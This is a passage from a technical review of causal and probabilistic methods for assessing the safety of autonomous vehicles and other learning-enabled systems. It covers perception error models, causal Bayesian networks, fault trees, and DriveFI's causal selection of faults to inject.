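They used these probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state, and added simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's motion. The probabilistic model checker PRISM then computed the chance that the aircraft would stray more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

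The published figures show how errors can compound in a closed loop. When the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight ahead, the controller correctly keeps it straight only 61% of the time, turning it right 27% of the time and left 12%. A second wrong command can make the first error worse, and the chance of exceeding 35 degrees within two steps is already about 1%.

PRISM took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop to analyse 30 steps, and a larger network would not enlarge the table. Accounting for the limited number of images took much longer. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for up to four steps, but analyses of more steps exceeded their two-hour limit.

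An engineer can change the controller in this model, or replace a row of the table to see what a better network would achieve. But the engineer cannot simulate the effect of rain, because the table has no row for it. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the mix of images stays the same over time and that the test images are independent, representative samples from it. For simplicity, they also treat errors in position and heading as independent of each other.

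The independence assumption matters most for the guard added to the system. The guard checks the activity inside the network and rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The system then takes another image, and gives up after a set number of rejections in a row (10 in the published code). The guard accepted 82% of the test images, and accuracy on these rose to 66% for position and 76% for heading. The model treats each new image as independent, with an 18% chance of rejection, so it gave a very small probability of giving up (about 0.00000003 for ten rejections in a row). But a real aircraft takes its next image of the same taxiway in the same light, so a guard that has rejected one image will probably reject the next.

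A table of miss rates, like the tables in a Bayesian network, is not enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in clear air and 40% in fog, and a car has just missed one in fog. If fog only adds misses to those that would happen anyway, there is a 75% chance that the detector would have found this pedestrian in clear air. If misses in fog and in clear air are independent, the chance is 90%. The table is consistent with both assumptions. With the detector itself, an engineer could render the same scene without fog and check the output.

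### Light, dark and intervals

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues divided the images from the earlier TaxiNet study into bright and dark. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. The researchers made a separate table for each group and calculated the worst-case chance of an error within 40 steps for an aircraft that very probably starts on the line and points straight along it. The chance was 3% with the bright table, 55% with the dark table, and 31% with a single table for all the images.

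The pooled figure is a reasonable average, since equal numbers of bright and dark runs would give about 29%. But it is far from the risk in either kind of light, and the engineer cannot use it to predict the effect of floodlights. With separate tables for bright and dark light, the engineer can estimate that effect by setting the light to bright and recalculating. The estimate is right only if the light itself causes the difference in risk. If the dark images also came from a different taxiway, for example, the taxiway would be a confounder.

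Cleaveland and colleagues give two reasons why even a table with the right conditions can understate the risk. The data are limited, so each measured rate may be too low by chance. Each row also covers a range of situations. A row for pedestrians 20 to 30 metres away might show 10% misses when the true rate rises from 5% at the near end to 15% at the far end. They replace each probability with an interval wide enough to account for both problems, and prove that the resulting model is conservative with high probability. In their braking tests, the model was conservative, while simpler models were not. Peper and colleagues add a check on whether such intervals still hold in a new environment.

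Other work changes what the table contains. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) gives probabilities for sets of possible states instead of single estimates. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses no probabilities and allows TaxiNet's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. Its analysis therefore does not depend on a measured error rate, but it cannot show how likely an accident is.

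### Five misses in a row

Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. Now suppose that in 1% of scenes, perhaps those with a low sun behind the pedestrian, the detector misses 90% of images, while the overall average stays at 10%. The miss rate in the other scenes is then about 9.2%. The probability of five misses in a row is 0.01 × 0.9⁵ + 0.99 × 0.092⁵, or about 0.0059. This is about 590 times higher than with independent misses, and almost all of it comes from that 1% of scenes.

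The effect of assuming independence depends on how many consecutive misses it takes to cause a collision. On a wet road, two were enough in the earlier example, and dropping the assumption raises their probability only from 1% to 1.6%. On a dry road it takes six, and the assumption makes their probability more than 5,000 times too low.

Many cars also have a tracker, a program that keeps a record of objects for a while after the detector stops detecting them. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. With the rates above, the probability of 14 misses in a row is one in 100 trillion if they are independent, but about one in 440 if they cluster in the bad scenes. Assuming independence exaggerates a system's safety more when the system can tolerate more misses.

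Pai's example is an aircraft system that warns pilots about No Entry signs. The system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of 12 images, and it must not miss a sign in more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. Pai treats the images as independent and requires the detector to miss the sign in no more than 10% of them. At a 10% miss rate, and if the images are independent, the system would miss a sign about once in 20,000 operations.

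Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated, so the calculation cannot verify a finished system. Pai still defends it as a way to set requirements, partly because random misses are better than the worst case, in which the detector misses every image. The 10% figure is still not enough as a requirement on its own, because a detector with the clustered misses described above would meet it and fail in about 1% of operations, 50 times the limit. Pai's additional limit on failures per taxi operation would exclude this detector, but engineers would have to test the detector on realistic sequences of images to discover that it exceeds the limit.

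*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) also treats correlation between observations as the main technical concern in its safety bound. It sets aside part of the permitted risk for surroundings in which the robot cannot detect things safely. For the car, an engineer would count every low-sun scene as a failure and calculate the risk for the rest, but would still need to know how common low-sun scenes are.

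### An error model with memory

Another way to represent runs of misses is to make each output depend on the previous one. Piazzoni and colleagues built a model of this kind from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, each 20 seconds long. They ran the perception software from Apollo, an open-source driving system, on the recordings and compared its output with the labels in nuScenes. They divided the area around the car into zones 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, and distinguished four levels of occlusion. For each combination of zone and occlusion level, they fitted a two-state Markov chain, with the states "detected" and "not detected", and a distribution of the object's position errors.

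In a simulator test with these models connected to Apollo's planner, a pedestrian walked out in front of the car. With the error model for a camera alone, the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99% of 500 runs. With the model for lidar, or for all the sensors together, it never did. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, so detection rates would not have revealed the problem. It placed the pedestrian so far from the true position that the planner did not predict a collision.

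In such a model, an engineer can hold the detector in the "not detected" state for half a second, or make misses last longer without changing their average rate. The model needs far less computing than simulated images, but it needs labelled sequences, and many combinations of zone and occlusion have little data. Piazzoni and colleagues therefore use data from neighbouring zones to help estimate each zone's behaviour. The labels are also half a second apart, and the example car takes five images in that time.

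Piazzoni and colleagues' model generates errors only for objects that are present, so it leaves out false detections, such as those that could make the car brake for a pedestrian who does not exist. The model is also hard to validate. Piazzoni and colleagues say that a proper test would compare the car's behaviour under the model with its behaviour on a physical track. Checking that the errors have the right size and distribution is easier but, in their view, probably less effective.

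Conditioning only on the previous image is not enough when the cause of the misses lasts longer. In the low-sun example, a miss follows a miss about 16% of the time across all scenes. A two-state chain fitted to this figure gives a probability of about 0.00007 for five misses in a row, which is 80 times too low, because its state records whether the last image was a miss but not whether the sun is low. A separate chain for low-sun scenes would correct this. In a structural causal model, lasting glare should be a variable with an arrow to every image it affects.

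### Road hazards at intersections

An engineer who wants to simulate a year of driving may prefer a model that leaves out individual images, such as the one in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025). The car in this model is always in one of eight states, depending on whether it is in an intersection or between intersections, whether it is travelling faster than 15 metres per second, and whether it needs to brake for a hazard. A hazard here is an event on the road, such as the car in front slowing down. The car may detect the hazard in time, detect it late or miss it, and any of these can end in an accident. Accidents at high speed count as serious and the rest as minor.

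Popov and colleagues estimated the transition rates between the eight states from recordings of human drivers. Some of these estimates rest on little data, since 7 of the 56 possible transitions never occurred and another 4 occurred at most four times. For a fast car between intersections, they set the average time it overlooks a hazard at 0.8 seconds. They had no suitable data on how often a detected hazard still leads to an accident, so they tried a range of values.

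Popov and colleagues then calculated the risk over 9,100 hours, a little more than a year of non-stop driving. In one set of experiments, the planner was perfect as long as the car detected the hazard in time. If the car initially overlooked one hazard in 1,000, the probability of a serious accident was about 0.1%, and of a minor one 0.12%. In another set, detection was perfect but the planner failed at a rate of 0.00001, presumably per hour like the model's other rates, and the probabilities were higher, at about 1.2% and 2%. They conclude that safety is very sensitive to the reliability of the planner, which in their model includes any safety monitor.

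The inputs for detection and planning have no common scale, since one is a probability per hazard and the other a rate over time. The detection experiments also assume that the car eventually detects every hazard and never has an accident before it does. These results therefore do not show that detection matters less than planning.

The comparisons between road conditions are more useful. Popov and colleagues intervened on the model by letting detection fail in only one state at a time. For a fast car, failures between intersections caused more serious accidents than failures in intersections, while for a slow car, failures in intersections caused more of the minor ones. Popov and colleagues suggest that developers first improve detection for fast driving between intersections.

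In this model, hazards appear regardless of whether the car noticed the previous one, but a real car that brakes late may end up too close to the car in front and soon have to brake again. The model also gives every hazard in a given state the same chance of being overlooked, so it cannot represent a foggy evening on which the car overlooks one hazard after another.

### From training data to failure

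None of these models explains why the detector misses people. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) does so by adapting Avižienis and colleagues' chain from fault to error to failure. In Burton's version, causes such as gaps in the training data, an unsuitable network design or a change in the surroundings leave the trained network with an insufficiency. When a triggering condition, such as a pedestrian carrying a sheet of cardboard, exposes this insufficiency, the network makes an error. The error becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing does not compensate for it and the system can act unsafely as a result.

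Later processing can often filter out isolated errors, but Burton warns that consecutive ones may be harder to detect. Missed pedestrians may also be harder to catch than false detections, since software can check whether a listed pedestrian moves plausibly but has nothing to check if the list is empty. Burton therefore states the requirement for a pedestrian detector over any sequence of N images, where the developers choose N to suit the car.

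Burton matches each type of error to its causes and to possible remedies. If the network misses pedestrians because the training data lack variety, developers can balance the training set, and the car can compare the camera's output with other sensors. If small changes in the image cause the misses, developers can train the network on deliberately disturbed images. If misleading patterns in the training data cause false detections, the car can run plausibility checks.

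Burton argues that a measured failure rate is not enough evidence, because tests can cover only a small part of what the car will meet. Developers also need evidence about the network's insufficiencies, how many errors the later processing catches, and their design choices. Even then, Burton calls the step from this evidence to the actual failure rate a "leap of faith" that developers should make as small as possible.

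Burton's account is a causal graph without equations for most of its arrows, so it cannot predict how many fewer pedestrians the network would miss if developers added 1,000 images of people carrying cardboard to the training set. Simulated images, error tables and models with memory cannot predict this either, because they all describe a network that has already been trained. To find out, developers have to retrain the network and measure its errors again.

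## How failures spread through a system and become hazards

Burton's chain from training data to failure includes hardly any numbers. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) quantifies part of such a chain. It starts with road conditions, such as weather and traffic, and calculates how much the miss rate at the end of the chain would change if an engineer could set one of those conditions. The model is a causal Bayesian network, in which every arrow runs from cause to effect. The data are illustrative and do not come from a real system, so the results show how the method works but not how much dense traffic affects any actual car.

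### Bright images and bad weather

The simpler of the two examples has three variables. Weather influences how brightly lit an object is, and both weather and light influence whether a camera-based detector finds it. It is sunny 60% of the time, rainy 30% and snowy 10%. The top three rows of the table below give the detector's miss rates in each kind of weather, and the bottom two rows follow from them.

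| | Low light | Medium light | High light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 4.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Rain | 7.5% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Snow | 11.0% | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| All weather, as observed | 8.2% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| All weather, under intervention | 5.75% | 5.1% | 5.85% |

Medium light gives the lowest miss rate in every kind of weather. An engineer who has only a log of light levels and misses will nevertheless conclude that more light is always better, because bright objects mostly appear on sunny days. Of the objects in high light, 82.5% are in sunshine, 15% in rain and 2.5% in snow, so their miss rate is 0.825 × 4% + 0.15 × 8% + 0.025 × 10.5%, or about 4.8%, the lowest of the three light levels in the log. Under the intervention do(high), the weather keeps its usual mix, and the miss rate is 0.6 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.1 × 10.5%, or 5.85%, the highest of the three levels when each is set by intervention.

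Gansch and colleagues then add software that adjusts the brightness of each image before it reaches the detector. Without the software, the detector misses 5.5% of objects. An engineer guided by the log would brighten the images, which raises the miss rate to 5.66%, while one guided by the causal effect would move them towards medium brightness, which lowers it to 5.39%. The improvement is small partly because this software leaves 90% of the dark images dark. If it could give every image medium brightness, the miss rate would fall to 5.1%.

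These figures come from a model that uses the same miss rates for the detector whether software brightens the image or more light shines on the object. It seems doubtful that the rates would match for dark images, because software cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. An engineer would need to run the detector on adjusted images to find out.

### The same two sensors as a tree and as a network

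The larger example is a perception system with two sensors, each with its own detection algorithm, and a fusion step that combines their results. Small objects and occlusion impair sensor 1, while dense traffic and distance impair sensor 2. The fusion step almost always reports an object that at least one sensor has found, and it misses 95% of the objects that neither has found.

Gansch and colleagues model this system both as a fault tree and as a causal Bayesian network. The fault tree treats the four triggering conditions as independent basic events. In the network, occlusion depends on the size of the object and on the traffic, since other vehicles can block the view. Dense traffic therefore affects both sensors and is a confounder for occlusion and the fused result. Variables in the network can also have more than two values (occlusion can be large, partial or absent), and a cause can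 make an effect more likely without guaranteeing it.

The shared cause makes little difference to the total. The network's tables give a fused miss rate of about 19 in 100,000, and multiplying the sensors' average miss rates would give a figure only about 5% lower. In the earlier example, the same shortcut was wrong by a factor of more than 80 because fog greatly impaired both sensors. The error is small here because dense traffic raises sensor 1's miss rate only from about 1.4% to 1.6%.

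The tree and the network differ much more in how much each condition contributes. Fault tree analysts often use risk reduction worth, which is the probability of failure divided by the probability of failure when a given basic event does not occur. The tree gives an infinite value for both dense traffic and distance, which would mean that removing either one eliminates every miss. The network gives values of 3.6 and 2.3, which means that 28% of misses would remain without dense traffic and 43% without distant objects. The infinite values come from the tree's strict gates, and an engineer who relied on them would greatly overestimate how many misses could be prevented by avoiding busy roads.

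### Ranking the conditions

In a fault tree with independent basic events, observing that an event is absent gives the same result as removing it by intervention. In a network with confounders, the results may differ, so Gansch and colleagues define measures based on interventions. Let Y be a fused miss, x the state of a condition, and x_ref a reference state such as "no occlusion".

- Relative causal effect = P(Y | do(x)) / P(Y | do(x_ref))
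- Interventional risk reduction worth = P(Y) / P(Y | do(x_ref))

The relative causal effect measures how much worse the outcome is when the condition is present. The interventional risk reduction worth is the factor by which the overall miss rate would fall if the condition were always in its reference state.

| Condition (and reference state) | Relative causal effect | Risk reduction worth, observed | Risk reduction worth, interventional |
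|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic (light) | 9.64 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| Distant object (close) | 5.36 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Large occlusion (none) | 3.95 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| Small object (normal) | 2.66 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

The observed and interventional values differ only for occlusion, because it is the only one of the four conditions with causes in the model. Unoccluded objects tend to be in light traffic, where sensor 2 also works better. Removing all occlusion would therefore prevent only 49% of misses, less than the 60% an engineer would expect from comparing the miss rate for unoccluded objects with the average.

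The relative causal effect does not reflect how common a condition is. For a condition with two states and no causes in the model, the interventional risk reduction worth equals 1 + p × (relative causal effect − 1), where p is how often the condition occurs. Objects are distant 30% of the time, which gives 1 + 0.3 × 4.36, or 2.31. A condition that made misses ten times as likely but occurred 1% of the time would score only 1.09, while one that doubled them and occurred half the time would score 1.5. An engineer trying to reduce total misses would therefore start with the second condition. But a car can have few misses overall and still be dangerous whenever the sun is low, so the relative causal effect is worth checking too.

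Both measures also depend on the reference state. Average traffic makes misses 1.6 times as likely as light traffic does, but only about 0.3 times as likely as a mixture of light and dense traffic does, so it can count as either a danger or a protection.

### Two routes from traffic to a missed object

Dense traffic can cause a miss by hiding an object from sensor 1 or by impairing sensor 2. A path-specific effect measures the effect of changing a variable through only one such route. For the occlusion route, the model computes occlusion as if traffic were dense and sensor 2's miss rate as if traffic were light. Traffic can't be both dense and light, but engineers could produce the same effect by building a sensor 2 that works as well in dense traffic as in light traffic.

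Probability tables are enough to calculate the path-specific effects in this model because it has no hidden confounders and the two paths from traffic density start with different arrows. Path-specific effects are counterfactual quantities, which often require more than probability tables.

The fused system misses about 4 objects in 100,000 in light traffic and 39 in dense traffic. Gansch and colleagues attribute 2% of this increase to the occlusion route alone and 82% to the sensor 2 route alone. The remaining 15% or so arises only when traffic acts through both routes together. The fusion step usually misses an object only if both sensors miss it, so the fused miss rate is roughly the product of the two sensors' miss rates. Dense traffic multiplies sensor 1's rate by about 1.2 and sensor 2's by about 8.4, which makes fused misses nearly ten times as common. Adding up the separate effects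 leaves out the misses that happen because both sensors have got worse.

As a result, the share assigned to one route depends on the state of the other. Suppose engineers stop dense traffic from increasing occlusion, perhaps by mounting sensor 1 higher, but leave its other effects in place. According to the network's tables, this would remove about 18% of the extra misses, because sensor 2 is already performing badly and more depends on sensor 1. Using the 2% as the benefit of this change would underestimate it by a factor of eight.

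Pairs of conditions behave similarly. Large occlusion multiplies the miss rate by 3.95 in light traffic, and dense traffic multiplies it by 8.13 when there is no occlusion. Together they multiply it by 32.1. Gansch and colleagues observe that pairs of conditions that affect only one sensor rank relatively low, since the other sensor compensates. Small, largely hidden objects fit this pattern, with a factor of 9.7. Distant objects in dense traffic fit it less well, with a factor of 23 even though nearly all of the effect passes through sensor 2.

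They also conclude that the fusion step is the most critical component and that a better fusion algorithm would substantially reduce misses, but their tables give little support for this. When only one sensor finds an object, the fusion step loses it just once in 10,000 times, and nearly 99% of the misses after fusion are objects that neither sensor found. To reduce misses substantially, an algorithm would have to report objects that both sensors are currently missing, for example by keeping track of a pedestrian detected a moment earlier. The network describes a single moment, so it cannot show how well that would work, or whether a miss lasts long enough to stop the car from braking in time.

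### Turning existing diagrams into causal models

Companies that already have fault trees can reuse them to build causal models. *Practical Causal Models for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ibrahim, Kacianka and colleagues, 2019) describes a partly automatic process that converts three kinds of diagram into causal models and joins them, using a drone as the example. These are structural models of the kind Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl use to define actual causes.

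The basic idea for a fault tree is simple. Each event becomes a variable that is either true or false, and each gate becomes a structural equation. For a car with a camera and a lidar, part of the result might be:

- Pedestrian missed := camera misses AND lidar misses
- No braking := pedestrian missed OR brakes fail

An engineer can now set "lidar misses" to false and rerun the equations. An attack tree, which breaks an attacker's goal down into the steps that could achieve it, can be converted in the same way. If the attack tree includes dazzling the camera with a laser and the fault tree includes a blinded camera, the combined model can show the whole route from the laser to the collision, while each tree shows only part of it.

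A timed failure propagation graph also records how long a failure takes to spread, by giving each arrow a shortest and a longest delay. For example, a broken lens heater might let the lens mist over after one to five minutes. In a model with time labels, the equation for mist at time t depends on whether the heater was already broken at time t − d, where d is an outside variable between one and five minutes. If the car hit a pedestrian 40 seconds after the heater broke, an investigator can rule out the heater as a cause.

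Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the converted models can represent things the original models cannot, including an event that failed to occur and a cause that acts before another can. Engineers can also add further knowledge about the system to the converted models, which matters because conversion does not repair an incomplete tree.

Some gates also express definitions rather than causes. "The car brakes late or not at all" means that it does not brake in time, and no one could change one without changing the other. Similarly, the fault tree by Gansch and colleagues has events for an "active insufficiency" in each sensor, which they dropped from the network because they regard them as devices for calculating probabilities rather than real causes.

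### From a missed pedestrian to a hazard

Failing to detect a pedestrian does not always create a hazard, because the car may be slow or far away. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr et al., 2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, extends the causal graph to a measure of danger on the road. One such measure is the Brake Threat Number, which compares the deceleration a car needs with the deceleration available.

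In the braking model, for example, a delay of 0.4 seconds leaves the car 24 metres in which to stop from 15 metres per second, so it needs to brake at 4.7 m/s². A dry road allows 7 m/s², so the ratio of required to available braking is 0.67. On a wet road it is 0.94. With a delay of 0.8 seconds, the ratios are 0.89 and 1.25. Braking can no longer prevent the collision when the ratio is above 1, which happens here only when detection is late and the road is wet.

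Koopmann and colleagues use reduced friction, defined as a friction coefficient of 0.4 or less, as their main example. At 0.4, the car can brake at no more than about 3.9 m/s², and the ratio reaches 1.2 even with the shorter delay. The analyst draws a graph of the causes and effects of reduced friction, then checks whether weather, temperature and tyres account for the observed cases. If they do, the analyst estimates how much low friction increases the danger and looks for variables that engineers can control. One possible rule is that the car must not operate when precipitation reaches 10 millimetres an hour and the temperature is at or below freezing.

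Such a rule selects when the car drives without changing the weather, so it is closer to observing than to intervening. The two give the same result for a variable without causes in the model, such as weather, but not for a variable like occlusion. A ban on driving where much is hidden would also keep the car out of dense traffic.

Koopmann and colleagues prefer rules of this kind to general ones such as "always keep 5 metres from other road users". A general rule may reduce the average danger, but it doesn't help a car that skids on an empty icy road, and it makes the car keep an unnecessary distance from parked vehicles. This criticism of the 5-metre rule is fair. However, a rule derived from a graph covers only the causes in the graph, whereas a general precaution, such as driving more slowly, also offers some protection against causes that no analyst has thought of.

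### Working back to requirements

Engineers can also use the equations in reverse, starting with an outcome they want to avoid and working out what each component must do to prevent it. In the braking model, the longest safe delay at 15 metres per second is 0.93 seconds on a dry road, as before, but only 0.5 seconds on a wet one, so the requirement for the detector depends on the weather. If the detector needs 0.8 seconds in rain, the planner must compensate by keeping the speed below about 13.8 metres per second (50 km/h).

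In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) propose a general format for such reasoning, the structural causal world model. It describes the conditions under which a system can operate safely, using logical constraints (such as "the stopping distance must not exceed the gap"), probabilities and causal relations. They intend engineers to use the same model to analyse hazards, derive requirements for each part and monitor the system while it runs. Their examples come from driving, but they intend the format for any safety-critical field.

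Elsewhere in AI, "world model" usually means a learned internal representation that a system uses to predict what will happen next. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that prediction is not enough for a safety argument, because engineers also need to know how safety changes if, for example, visibility gets worse while the car is driving. Zou also notes that separate teams often maintain separate models for perception, simulation, monitoring and the safety case, each with its own assumptions about uncertainty and acceptable risk. A single causal model would at least make disagreements between them easier to find. Whether one model can serve all these purposes without becoming unmanageable is an open question that worked examples cannot settle.

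*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) addresses one part of this problem, the safety case. It uses a formal vocabulary to express the argument about the training data, network design and testing of the learned object detector in an automated valet parking system.

### A hydrogen train

STPA identifies unsafe commands but does not estimate how likely they are to cause harm. Riccardi, Compare and colleagues (2025), in *Structural causal modeling and STPA for the risk analysis*, add a structural causal model to estimate this likelihood for hydrogen-powered trains on the line between Brescia and Edolo in northern Italy. The train had not yet been built, so the equations came from physics, expert judgement and simulations of gas flow.

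STPA showed that whether a hydrogen tank's valve can safely release gas depends on the surroundings. It is unsafe for the valve to stay shut if the pressure in the tank rises too far, but it is also unsafe for it to open in a tunnel, where the gas cannot disperse. The analysis thus identified variables that the causal model needed, including the free space around the leak. The model's outcome is the distance from the leak within which the gas can still burn. A fire occurs if there is an ignition source within that distance.

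Riccardi and colleagues estimate a 5% chance of fire when a leak occurs in the open air with an ignition source half a metre away. They also estimate that 9% of the releases that cause no fire in the open would have caused one in a tunnel with a wall or ceiling no more than half a metre away. They describe this as almost double the original risk, but the 5% is a share of all open-air releases, whereas the 9% is a share of only those that caused no fire.

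### The arc detector at Siemens

Requirements for a learned component have to include requirements for its training data. *Causal models for specifying requirements in industrial ML-based software* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal graph to derive them for a prototype at Siemens. The prototype uses a small neural network to detect electric arcs from the current in a direct-current circuit. These arcs can jump across a gap in the circuit and start a fire.

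In a series of workshops, researchers and company staff drew a graph of what affects the current. They found that the load, meaning the equipment connected to the circuit, influences both the current and the arc. The existing training data included only a simple, constant load, so the network could not learn to tell an arc from a change of load. The graph led to a requirement for training data with varying loads. The detector cannot measure the load during operation, but different loads leave different high-frequency patterns in the current, so another requirement was to give the network the frequency spectrum as an additional input.

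A causal graph can also show which data to leave out of a network's inputs. Two unrelated causes become correlated once the data are sorted by their common effect. Heyn and colleagues give the example of rain and a bad road surface, either of which lengthens a car's braking distance. If a network receives the braking distance as an input, it may learn to associate rain with good roads, because rain alone is enough to cause a long stop.

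The team trained networks with and without the new requirements and tested them on a type of load absent from all the training data. The network that met both requirements detected more arcs but also raised more false alarms, with the share of arc-free samples classified correctly falling from 93% to 89%. The improvement in detecting arcs was about three times as large as this drop, and Heyn and colleagues conclude that the change was worthwhile because a missed arc can cause a fire.

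That comparison leaves out how rare arcs are. Each sample covers a hundredth of a second, but a fault might occur once in ten years of continuous operation, according to Heyn and colleagues. If every positive result triggered an alarm, an error rate of 11% would mean about 11 false alarms a second. A finished product would have to combine many samples before cutting the power, and its performance, like the pedestrian detector's, would depend on how errors cluster over time.

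The results support one claim in the graph. Adding the frequency spectrum helped the network that had trained on varying loads but made the other network worse at detecting arcs, which is plausible if the spectrum is useful mainly as a substitute for the load. The team may not have needed a graph to get better data, though. An experienced engineer might well have suggested varying the load, and the team did not compare their data with a set that engineers had improved without a graph.

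### What the experts left out

In all of these methods, the graph is only as complete as the knowledge of the people who drew it. If the experts in the brightness example had forgotten the weather, their graph would have contained a single arrow from light to detection. With no confounder in the graph, the effect of do(high) would equal the observed miss rate of 4.8%. Brighter images would then wrongly appear to be the better choice, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

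Some omissions do less damage. If the pattern on a pedestrian's coat affects only the camera, the camera's average miss rate already includes that effect and stays correct as long as people keep wearing similar coats. The dangerous omissions are common causes, such as weather in the brightness example or fog that affects two sensors.

The objection does not favour fault trees either. As Koopmann and colleagues point out, an arrow in a causal graph means only that an influence is possible, and the substantive assumptions lie in the missing arrows. A fault tree with independent basic events relies on many such assumptions without displaying them. In a graph, a colleague can at least see that two variables have no arrow between them and ask why.

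People may still all overlook the same thing. Heyn and colleagues warn that experts can become more overconfident with experience and tend to favour the explanations that come to mind first. They recommend working in groups and keeping competing graphs when experts disagree, so that later data can rule some out.

Riccardi and colleagues accepted that nobody can test whether a model includes every relevant factor, and asked how strong a missing factor would have to be to matter. They estimated the effect of turbulence on the distance at which hydrogen can burn. Then they calculated how strongly a hidden confounder would have to influence both turbulence and distance to shift the estimate by 1.0, nearly its whole value. A confounder about as strong as the release speed or the available space could do so. Such a confounder seemed possible, so the experts searched for one and identified humidity,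 which the STPA had missed. Including humidity changed the estimated effect only from 1.13 to 1.21, with overlapping confidence intervals, but the experts agreed to include it in later simulations. They repeated the exercise and added no further factors.

This is a useful way to prompt experts, but it is not an independent check on them, because the calculation shows only how strong a missing factor would have to be, and the same experts then judge whether such a factor is likely to exist. They can make that judgement for hydrogen because the physics of gases is well understood. For a car, they can probably be trusted on the arrows from late detection to braking and collision. They are harder to trust on the arrows into the neural network, because an expert on roads may not know which features of an image cause the network to miss a person.

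## Injecting faults as interventions

In fault injection, a tester deliberately corrupts a signal or component during a run and observes the effect. A test program might delete a pedestrian from the detector's list for one image, or replace a throttle command of 0.2 with 0.6. Engineers can then find out how missing a pedestrian would affect the car, even if they don't know which image features make the network miss one.

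This is an intervention because, for that one step, the test program sets the list that the image would normally determine, and every other rule stays the same. The tester also picks the moment, so rain does not confound the result as it does in driving logs.

Some real faults affect several variables at once, though. A drop in supply voltage might blank the camera and weaken the brake pump, and a tester who blanks only the camera will underestimate the danger.

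Testing every possible fault is difficult in practice because a fault can occur in any variable at any moment, and each trial in a detailed simulator takes minutes. A fast causal model can first predict the outcome of each fault, so that only those it predicts to be dangerous are run in the simulator.

### How DriveFI picks a fault

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) introduced DriveFI, a tool that works this way. It starts from a safety margin, δ = d_safe − d_stop, where d_safe is the distance to the nearest object in the car's path and d_stop is the distance the car needs to brake to a halt. For the example car on a dry road, δ is the 13.9 metres left for the detection delay.

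A fault f is critical if δ is positive in the normal run but zero or negative under do(f). DriveFI predicts the margin under do(f) using a causal Bayesian network repeated over three time steps. Within each step, the arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software, from the car's picture of its surroundings to the raw throttle, brake and steering commands, and then to the smoothed commands that reach the wheels. Other arrows link each step to the next. DriveFI takes the graph from the software's architecture instead of inferring it from data.

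Each variable in the network is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise. Jha and colleagues fitted the weights to simulated drives, some normal and some with random faults. They needed the drives with faults because some variables hardly change in normal driving, so normal data cannot show what happens when they change.

The selection then works as follows:

1. Run the scenario once without faults and record every variable at every step.
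2. In the network, set one variable to a wrong value at one step. Keep the recorded values of the variables that do not depend on it, and compute the car's most likely speed, heading and steering angle one step later.
3. Use the equations of motion to compute the new stopping distance, and from it the margin.
4. If the margin is no longer positive, add the fault to a list.
5. After going through every fault at every step, inject the listed faults one at a time in the full simulator.

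In one DriveFI example, a car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second when another vehicle cuts in and reduces the margin from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI raises the throttle at that moment and the car crashes. If the car brakes at 7 m/s², an increase of just 0.4 metres per second adds 1.9 metres to its stopping distance at this speed, which is nearly the whole margin. A few seconds earlier, the same fault would have used up about a tenth of it.

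### 561 faults in 68 scenes

Jha and colleagues tried the selection on Apollo, the open-source driving system, in three simulated city scenarios. Each scenario has 2,400 scenes, one per camera image, and there are 41 types of fault, such as full throttle or a deleted obstacle. That makes 98,400 candidate faults per scenario. At nine minutes a run, trying all of them would take 615 days.

The network took less than 4 hours to select 561 faults. In the simulator, 460 of them (82%) proved hazardous, meaning the car came within a metre of something in its path or left its lane. The 460 faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 scenes, and 95% of the hazards involved a pedestrian. By contrast, Jha and colleagues report that 5,000 random injections over several weeks found no hazards.

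The paper reports a speed-up of 3,690 times, but this compares 615 days for one scenario with a search that covered three, and it leaves out the 54 hours the simulator took to run the selected faults. Correcting for both gives 1,845 days against 58 hours, or a speed-up of about 760 times. The paper also gives 272 days in one place instead of 615, which would make the corrected speed-up about 340 times. Any of these figures would be a large saving.

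The comparison with random injection is only limited evidence for the benefit of causal selection. Of the 5,000 random runs, 2,400 flipped bits in the graphics processors of NVIDIA's driving system, on which nobody tried the selection. If the other 2,600 had all drawn from Apollo's list of candidate faults, they would have hit only about four of the 460 hazardous ones on average. The random runs found none, which mostly confirms that dangerous single faults are rare. Longer-lasting faults did cause hazards without a causal model to select them. In one run, 30 consecutive steps of full throttle left the car too little time to recover.

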